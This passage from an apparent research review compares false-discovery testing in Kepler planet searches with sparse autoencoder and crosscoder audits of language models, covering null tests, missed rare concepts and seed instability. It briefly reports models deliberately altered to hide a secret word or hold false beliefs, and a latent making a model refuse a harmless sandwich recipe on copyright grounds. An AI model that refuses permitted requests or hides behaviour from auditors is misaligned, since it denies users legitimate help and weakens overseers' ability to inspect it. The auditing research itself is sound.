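Researchers can measure false finds by searching material that contains nothing to find. Everything the search reports is then false, so nobody has to check each item. The Kepler team added artificial planet signals to its data to learn how many planets its search missed. It also removed the real planet signals to learn how much of what it found was noise.

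### Light curves without planets

Thompson and colleagues removed the planet signals in two ways. In one, they turned every light curve upside down by multiplying it by −1. The software looks only for dips, so it ignores transits, which now appear as brightenings. Many kinds of noise look roughly the same upside down, so they still set off detections.

In the other, they cut the four years of data into one-year blocks and reversed their order, so that a planet's transits no longer recurred at regular intervals. Seasonal noise stayed in place because every block still began at the same point in the year. Some of this noise arose because the spacecraft rolled about every 90 days, which moved some stars on and off noisy parts of the detector. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025), a paper on the share of stars with an Earth-like planet, describes the altered data as a ground truth in a statistical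 sense, with realistic false alarms and no detectable planets.

The data still needed cleaning. In some pairs of stars, one star's gravity briefly magnifies the other's light, which looks like a transit when the data are turned upside down. The team removed 54 systems that could produce such signals, along with stars that had known planet candidates or eclipsing companions. Of the 28,735 false alarms that remained, the Robovetter accepted 119, or 0.4 per cent.

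This is a false-positive rate. To get from there to a false-discovery share, the team also needed to know how many detections the Robovetter had rejected in the real data:

share of candidates that are noise = (rejected ÷ accepted) × (1 − E) ÷ E

Here E is the share of null detections that the Robovetter rejects, about 0.996. In the real data it rejected 28,500 detections and accepted 4,034. If 119 false alarms pass for every 28,616 it rejects, about 119 should have passed in the real data. That is 3 per cent of the 4,034 candidates, so the catalogue is 97 per cent reliable.

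The Robovetter's results were less reliable than overall for faint signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, which include any planets like the Earth. It accepted only 1.2 per cent of the null detections in this range, but real planets are so scarce there, and noise so common, that the reliability was about 37 per cent, meaning roughly six in ten of the candidates were noise. An earlier study had found that the estimated number of small planets in Earth-like orbits around Sun-like stars changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a few candidates were real.

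The 37 per cent is uncertain because it depends on which noise the null data contain. With the inverted data alone, the Robovetter rejected 98.5 per cent of false alarms and the reliability was 24 per cent. With the scrambled data alone, it rejected 99.1 per cent and the reliability was 51 per cent. Inversion preserves image artefacts that recur once per spacecraft year and are hard to reject, while scrambling produces too few of them. But inversion also turns the sudden drops in brightness that follow a cosmic-ray hit into jumps, so the inverted data lack those drops. Thompson and colleagues think the true reliability is somewhere between the two figures.

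They also used the same null data to set the Robovetter's thresholds, so it may do a little better on these false alarms than on other noise. No threshold would have completely separated false alarms from real detections. According to *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019), many of the Robovetter's measurements take overlapping values for the two, particularly when signals are weak and periods are long.

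The team could choose how many real planets to miss in exchange for fewer false detections. It scored each detection by rerunning the Robovetter 10,000 times with slightly altered measurements and recording how often the detection passed. Keeping only the faint, long-period detections that scored above 0.6 raised the reliability to 85 per cent, and the Robovetter still kept just over half of the artificial planets. The estimated number of real planets, after correction for false detections and missed planets, barely changed.

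This kind of null test does not detect when people misread a real signal. Two stars that eclipse each other, for example, cause a real dip in brightness that passes every check against noise. *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) therefore multiplies the reliability against noise by the probability that the signal is not a false positive of this kind. A search through latents needs the same two factors, since a latent can be real and still have the wrong label.

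### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A language model with random weights is the closest equivalent to an upside-down light curve. It has learned no concepts, so an SAE trained on its activations has no learned concepts to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

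They randomised the models in several ways. One version used the weights from before the first step of training. Another replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they also kept a trained model but replaced every token with fresh noise, so the same word gave the model a different input each time it appeared.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each. They then gave Llama texts with certain tokens marked and had it judge from the description whether those tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance. The SAEs also often reproduced the activations of trained and randomised models similarly well.

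So a high score does not show that a model learned the concept in the label. One difference was that the randomised models' latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider spread of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A latent for one particular word is easy to describe accurately, but an untrained network can produce such a latent just by passing along the word's identity.

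This test is less clean than Kepler's because random weights remove what the model learned but leave the structure of the text. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing this structure faithfully. They propose that language is already sparse, since any given word or subject is rare, and that random networks preserve or even amplify this sparseness. They use small artificial examples to show that preservation and amplification are both plausible, but don't decide between them.

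However, an earlier study of single-layer transformers found that the same kind of score separated trained from random models well, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Another group found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The chess result still suggests a possible solution, because that study could compare latents with facts about the board, whereas a description score compares them only with other text.

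Steering is less exposed to this problem because an untrained model has no sensible behaviour to change. Anthropic steered with random latents as well as suspicious ones, which was a null test of the steering effect, not of the latents' labels.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One version of the SAE fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the encoder, and another did the reverse. A third, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

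The soft-frozen version came close to a normal SAE on the usual measures:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a label which texts activate the latent | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variance captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on each of the top two measures. The editing test might swap some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

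Some of these scores are easy to reach by chance, because in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept. Even with completely fixed random directions, the best single latent detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting, the same as the normal SAE. Heidari and colleagues found the same effect when random directions, tried at enough layers, correlated with a model's statements about being tested.

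But "near random" understates how much the soft-frozen version could learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma's activations at this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version's encoder also had no restriction at all. The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse, capturing about 0.6 of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing.

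These measures apparently cannot be used to tell accurate directions from rough ones. Researchers using SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, had earlier treated good scores on such measures as evidence that SAEs find a model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest requiring new SAE designs to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

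### True directions that dictionaries miss

The same researchers also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activations from them, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data, which nobody could do for a real model.

When all the directions were equally common, an SAE with the top-k rule recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other recent designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Those three designs still captured about 67 per cent of the variance.

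In a more realistic version, some directions occurred in about one in 16 activations and others in one in 300,000. All four designs now captured about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

These are misses rather than false finds, but they affect what a search reports. If an SAE captures most of the variance with latents that match few of the true directions, many of its latents must be something else, such as mixtures. Unanticipated representations may also be hard to find this way, because they may well be rare, and giving a rare representation its own latent does little to lower an SAE's training loss.

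The artificial directions occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. That is probably true, but this experiment didn't test it, and the large gap between the results for the top-k rule and the similar BatchTopK rule shows that small differences in method can matter a lot.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

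Comparing two models is a natural way to look for something unforeseen, because it narrows the search to whatever changed. A crosscoder compares them using one dictionary for both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a crosscoder in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) to compare a base model, which only continues text, with the chat model developers made from it.

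Both models read the same text. Let x be the base model's activation and y the chat model's. The crosscoder computes one strength for each latent j from the two together:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + uⱼ · y + cⱼ)

It then rebuilds each activation with that model's own set of directions:

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

y′ = a + f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …

A latent thus has one strength but two directions, dⱼ for the base model and gⱼ for the chat model. In the original design, the L1 crosscoder, training reduces both reconstruction errors plus a penalty:

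λ[f₁(‖d₁‖ + ‖g₁‖) + f₂(‖d₂‖ + ‖g₂‖) + …]

If the base model has no use for a latent, training should shrink dⱼ to nothing. Researchers therefore look for new concepts with a score based on the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½[1 + (‖gⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) ÷ max(‖gⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖)]

The score is 1 for a latent that only the chat model uses, 0.5 for one that both use equally, and 0 for one that only the base model uses. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

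### How an old concept can look new

The score assumes that a short base direction means the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this assumption fails.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. Assume for simplicity that training squares the reconstruction errors and that λ is 1. The best contribution to the chat copy is the u that minimises (2 − u)² + u, which is 1.5. For the base copy, the expression to minimise is (0.4 − v)² + v, and no positive v does better than zero. The base direction therefore disappears and Δ is 1, so a concept that only became stronger looks new.

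The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with directions of length 1. One shared latent with strength f adds λf(1 + 1) to the training loss. Two separate latents, one for each model, add the same amount, λf(1 + 0) + λf(0 + 1), and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair instead, the chat model appears to have gained one concept and lost another. In their own L1 crosscoder, the researchers found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of the pairs were active on the same texts, as expected from decoupling, while others were active in quite different contexts.

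To catch both errors, they developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising the sum over many texts of

‖βfⱼgⱼ − x‖²

The check does the same for the chat model's activations, then divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the check separately to the base model's reconstruction and to what the reconstruction leaves out shows which error occurred. If the error was shrinkage, the concept appears in what was left out. If it was decoupling, the concept appears in the reconstruction, where other latents have supplied it.

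The remedy was to replace the penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts, k per text on average. This removes the direct pressure to shorten directions. It also discourages the pair of separate latents, because the pair takes up two of the available places and a shared latent takes up one.

The researchers counted a latent as falsely new if it scored at least 0.9 but had a ratio above 0.6:

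| Chat or specialised model | L1: flagged as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: flagged as new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The last two rows compare a specialised model with the model its developers started from. The paper gives BatchTopK's false share there as 0.0 per cent, but BatchTopK flagged nothing, so the share is undefined.

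The shorter lists leave out good candidates. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had ratios below 0.2, a strict standard for being new. The score flagged only 134 latents in all, so it missed more than half of these best candidates. The L1 crosscoder had just 13 latents that met the same standard, despite its much longer list.

Latent Scaling is a calculation on activations, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's normal ones. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK list closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring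 half did no better than the lower. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, which is good evidence that Latent Scaling helps identify latents that affect behaviour.

Some of the new latents are specific enough to be useful. One had a strength of 57 when a user asked the model "When were you scared?" and 16 when the question was about when people are scared. Another was active when a user stated something false. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part they reconstructed. The crosscoders also cannot distinguish a concept the chat model learned from one it already had and began to use in different places.

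### Comparing a model with itself

None of those comparisons was a true null test, because the two models differed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) reports one that compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy.

Their crosscoder needed such a test because they built it to look hard for small differences. When developers train a model further on narrow material, the changes inside may be slight, and an ordinary crosscoder spends its latents on the many things that stayed the same. The Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 80 per cent of its latents for differences. It also adds a term to the loss that rewards these latents, and only these, for predicting the gap between the two models' activations:

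‖(y − x) − [f₁(g₁ − d₁) + f₂(g₂ − d₂) + …]‖²

The training text includes 100,000 answers from each model, which exaggerates whatever the further training changed. The method might therefore report differences that don't exist.

The researchers used a variant of the length score in which 0.5 again means equal. Every latent set aside for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the lengths of its two directions were within about 3 per cent of each other. The researchers could not confirm a causal effect for any of these latents.

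The result is reassuring, but the test was easy. Kepler's null data had no planets but kept the noise, whereas this null has hardly any noise because two identical models give identical activations for the same text. In practice, any further training will shift a model in many ways that don't matter. A harder test would compare two copies further trained on different batches of the same harmless data, where real but meaningless changes could produce false positives.

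Kassem and colleagues tried each method on ten models that researchers had altered on purpose, for example by training them to believe false facts about baking or to keep a secret word. The paper also reports "false positive" rates, but it counts a false positive whenever a method failed to find any latent that caused the altered behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, for a rate of 0 per cent. A designated-shared-feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for what the models have in common, succeeded on six (40 per cent). Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each (60 per cent), although another passage in the paper lists five successes for one of them.

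Those are misses in ordinary terms, so the figures measure recall. A method that flagged one good latent and a thousand useless ones per model would also score 0 per cent. The paper does give enough data for a rough estimate of the share of false discoveries. The researchers examined the three highest-ranked latents for each model. In most cases only the top one had a causal effect, so two thirds of the finds were false. In some cases two had an effect, so a third were false. Either share is tolerable when there are only three latents to check.

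### Accepting more false finds to miss less

Crosscoders can also compare models that have different designs and different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, present this as a way to find "unknown unknowns" in a new model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own latents and the shared ones:

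loss = ‖x − x′(A and shared)‖² + ‖y − y′(B and shared)‖² + a small auxiliary term

An exclusive latent has no direction in the other model, so its length score is perfect by construction. The crosscoder would have exclusive latents even if the two models were identical. Showing that a latent is really exclusive therefore requires evidence other than its length score.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably true for real models. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept at all.

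They consider this a good trade for safety work, because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm that later checks can remove. That is right as long as the checks take little work. The first section's example of 20 important latents in a million shows how quickly the work grows, and a person who has rejected several hundred dull latents may reject an important one too.

For real models, they ran an independent check by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to translate a latent's direction, and steering both models. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were. A latent counted as highly exclusive if its translated direction failed to reproduce the effect. More of the new crosscoder's exclusive latents got the top exclusivity rating than the standard crosscoder's did.

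Most of the exclusive latents still did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen. They used steering to test candidates with worrying labels. They found a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, both of which they had expected from earlier work.

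Researchers found a latent in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the requested text. This is one of the clearer cases of an open search finding something the researchers weren't looking for, though the model's developer may have known about the behaviour.

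In three training runs with different random starting points, the Communist Party latent appeared every time. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in two, as did more specific latents for Chinese positions on subjects such as Taiwan. A latent that appears in only one run may be an artefact or a real concept that the other runs missed, and repetition alone cannot show which.

### What each figure counts

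Each of these results, like the 68 per cent artefact rate in the ZTF search, depends on what the researchers counted as a find and what they counted as false. Only the Kepler catalogue figures estimate the share of accepted finds that are noise.

| Test | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler vetting (Thompson and colleagues) | 0.4% | Detections in planet-free data that the Robovetter accepted |
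| Kepler catalogue (Thompson and colleagues) | 3% overall, about 63% for faint signals with long periods | Estimated share of accepted candidates that are noise |
| SAEs on untrained models (Heap and colleagues) | Often similar to trained models | How well labels predict where latents are active |
| Soft-frozen SAEs (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs | How well labels predict which texts activate latents |
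| SAEs on artificial data of varying frequency (Korznikov and colleagues) | 91–93% for three designs, 57% for top-k | True directions that the SAE missed |
| L1 crosscoder (Minder and colleagues) | 49.5–98.3% | Latents flagged as new that the earlier model also had |
| BatchTopK crosscoder (Minder and colleagues) | 0.7–13.4% in three comparisons, nothing flagged in two | Latents flagged as new that the earlier model also had |
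| Delta-Crosscoder on identical models (Kassem and colleagues) | None | Latents that stood out as different |
| Delta-Crosscoder and rivals on altered models (Kassem and colleagues) | 0%, 40% and 60% | Models in which the method found no causal latent, which are misses |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on artificial data (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Usually higher than for a standard crosscoder | "Exclusive" latents that matched a shared concept or none |

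## What no search of this kind can guarantee

Planted tests and null tests measure how a search performs on material researchers have prepared. Better algorithms and larger dictionaries could improve those results, but they could not guarantee that a search of a new model had found everything important, partly because outlier scores depend on how researchers encode the data.

### An outlier on one scale can be ordinary on another

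Many outlier scores estimate density, meaning how crowded the data are around an object. Suppose a survey contains 100 stars with periods spread evenly between 1 and 2 days, and 900 with periods spread evenly between 10 and 100 days. The density is 100 stars per day of period around 1.5 days but only 10 around 50 days, so a star with a 50-day period looks more unusual than one with a 1.5-day period.

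An astronomer could just as well record the logarithm of each period. This loses no information, because anyone can convert the numbers back, but it stretches the scale for short periods and squeezes it for long ones. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |f′(x)|

Here f is the re-encoding, and its slope f′(x) is how much it stretches the scale around x. For a base-10 logarithm the slope is 1/(2.303x), which gives these densities:

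| Period | Stars per day of period | Stars per unit of log period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 100 | 345 |
| 50 days | 10 | 1,151 |

The star with the 1.5-day period is now in the emptier region, so the ranking has reversed. With several measurements, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the re-encoding stretches volume, replaces the slope in the formula.

Isolation forests have the same weakness. In the earlier example of five stars that vary by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 per cent, the first random cut had an 84 per cent chance of isolating the 20 per cent star. On a logarithmic scale that chance falls to 54 per cent, and the chance of isolating the 1 per cent star rises from 5 to 23 per cent. Baron (2019) notes in *Machine Learning in Astronomy* that ordinary decision trees do not need rescaled data. Those trees learn where to cut from labels, but an isolation forest cuts at random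 points along the scale, so stretching part of the scale makes cuts there more likely.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem lies in using density to define outliers rather than in poor estimates of it. They propose that, with unlimited data, a sound method should flag the same objects under any continuous, invertible re-encoding, since changing the scale an astronomer uses does not change the star. Density-based methods fail this test even when the density is known exactly.

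They also prove that someone could choose in advance how density ranks the points. Let p(x) be the true density and s(x) any continuous score that stays above some positive number. If the re-encoding stretches the scale around each x by p(x)/s(x), the new density is p(x) ÷ [p(x)/s(x)] = s(x). When each point has many measurements, stretching one of them is enough. Giving every point the same score produces data in which density picks out no outliers.

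Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, does not help. Le Lan and Dinh show that when each data point consists of two or more measurements, a re-encoding can swap the densities of any ordinary point and any outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

In one illustration, nearly all of 15,625 coloured pixels are close to black. About one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they have about the same density as the near-black pixels, which are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger. A density score flags only the dark grey pixels, which look much like the near-black ones.

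The proofs assume continuous data and a density above zero everywhere. Activations are continuous for practical purposes. Text isn't, but the choice of how to split it into tokens can have an effect similar to the re-encodings in the proofs. One can fairly object that these re-encodings are contrived. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely tamper with data like this, but they reply that data are often shaped by factors nobody designed with outliers in mind, such as a camera's settings. Activations are a good example, because training shapes them to predict text, and nothing in training ensures that important things end up in sparse regions.

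Outlier searches can still succeed. The ZTF search found real objects by using 42 measurements that astronomers had chosen based on their knowledge of variable stars. The proofs imply that this kind of knowledge must come from outside the data.

One partial solution is to score each object by the ratio of two densities, one for the data and one for a background. A re-encoding divides both densities by the same slope, so the ratio doesn't change. But the researcher has to specify the background, which amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Comparing a model with its earlier version is similar, with the earlier version as the background.

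### Rare concepts may have no latent

A search that ranks latents instead of activations can miss some of what a model represents, because the latents don't capture everything in the activations. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE and found latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

They suspected that frequency was the reason. They took 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each word appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents:

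| SAE | Live latents | Frequency that gives roughly an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million latents | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million latents | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The chance of finding a concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the concept becomes more common. The curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide after adjusting for the number of live latents. If this pattern holds, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

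Suppose a representation in a model is active on 20 tokens in one of every 100,000 conversations, and conversations average 2,000 tokens. It is then active on one token in 10 million, so even the largest of these SAEs would have only about an even chance of including it. If it occurred in one conversation in a million, an SAE would need about 100 million live latents for the same chance.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because it extends a rule about words for foods and animals to something much more abstract. The researchers also could not tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two were similar. If the SAE's text matters, researchers can improve coverage of a subject by adding text about it, but only for subjects they have thought of. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format used to train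 Claude as an assistant, so concepts specific to that role may have been rarer there than in actual use.

A model may represent a concept even when no single latent stands for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor who read the latents one at a time would see two ordinary concepts and miss the city unless they thought to combine them.

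Later work supports the link with frequency. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) attributes the lack of a latent matching purple underparts to how few birds had them in a collection of bird photographs. The paper also found that an untrained SAE appears to match more concepts as its dictionary grows, so a rising match score is weak evidence of better coverage. The low recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found in artificial data, 7 to 9 per cent for three SAE designs, fits the same pattern.

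Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few directions from a fixed list, that no two concepts always occur together, and that the SAE allows the right number of latents to be active at once. Under these assumptions, an SAE too small for the whole list approximately recovers the most common concepts, and a larger SAE also recovers some rarer ones.

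One test of this used two text-embedding models and SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In an SAE with around 4,000 latents, about 70 per cent had a match in every larger SAE. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a reliable list of common concepts, but in a search for rare ones, the most interesting entries are likely to appear last.

### Why a larger dictionary may not fill the gaps

A larger dictionary may also use its extra latents on concepts it already covers. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy example with points arranged in a circle, like the days of the week in some models. An SAE could slightly reduce its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc. If activations contain many such shapes, covering them could use up latents that might otherwise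 have represented something rare.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examined what larger dictionaries add by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, which meant they held information the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased it because the smaller SAE already represented the same thing in another form.

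Some latents in the larger SAEs were combinations of simpler ones. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single latent. This lowers the sparsity penalty, but the larger SAE may then have no latent for "blue". A second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

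Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They found cases where a broad concept became harder to find as the dictionary grew but easier again at still larger sizes. The two groups studied different kinds of model, so the results may not conflict. Even on the optimistic view, an auditor cannot tell how large the dictionary must be, since nobody knows how many concepts a model has. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every concept in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

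### The part of the activation that no latent explains

The error in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) copy of an activation is sometimes called dark matter, after the unseen matter in the universe. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to predict it from the original activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation's numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

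The predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, so it probably includes concepts that a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across SAEs of very different widths, as long as the number of active latents was similar. If that trend continues, adding latents won't remove the unpredictable part. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

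We don't know whether the unpredictable part contains anything an auditor would want to know. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. They take this as a sign that the unpredictable part contains fewer unlearned concepts. But both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not just harmless noise. It could contain representations that are not directions, and no search through latents would find those.

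A small error can also be misleading. In some models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations and says little about the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the error along this direction from the rest:

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

Here w is the direction's share of the variance. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so when w is close to 1, the total unexplained share is tiny even if they reconstruct the rest poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Across the models tested, that unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 per cent.

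Even the more careful figures measure variance, which nobody can convert into a number of missing concepts. An important concept may contribute very little variance if it is rarely active. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that published figures for dark matter measure several different quantities, so readers cannot compare them directly.

### A second training run gives a different list

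Before training, software fills an SAE with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the latents of one SAE with those of the other, and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Only 30 per cent were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

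Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given that description could predict quite reliably which texts activated it. The closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated, so anyone who had trained only that SAE would probably have missed this one.

The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds varies greatly with their design. It was higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for those with the top-k rule, and it rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3 per cent of latents matched across five seeds, but each SAE had only 15 latents. Dictionaries large enough to include rare concepts seem to be the least consistent. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only dictionaries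 that meet certain conditions allow a unique description of each activation, and researchers do not know whether SAE dictionaries meet them.

The most detailed and most reassuring study of the problem is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an old and small language model. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, by a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. Most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

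Most of the unstable latents were uninteresting. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstructions and the model's predictions than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents from different runs also covered much of the same region of activation space, so the SAEs had often divided the same information in different ways.

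Keeping only the latents that reappear in several runs would remove many artefacts, but it would also tend to remove the unanticipated representations an open search is meant to find. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also describes rare or context-specific latents as tending to vary between runs. Unstable latents were found to have little effect on general text, but so would a latent that mattered only in rare and dangerous situations.

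### Estimating how much remains unseen

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much is missing from an incomplete list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this from their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a researcher repeatedly picks a random token from a random conversation, then picks one of the latents active on it and identifies its concept. After 10,000 such draws, 600 concepts have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw will be a new concept is

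(concepts seen exactly once) ÷ (number of draws) = 600 ÷ 10,000 = 6 per cent

To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 draws at random. Its concept is missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared exactly once in the whole set, which is true of 600 draws, or 6 per cent. The next draw is in almost the same position as the one set aside, so the chance that its concept is new is also about 6 per cent.

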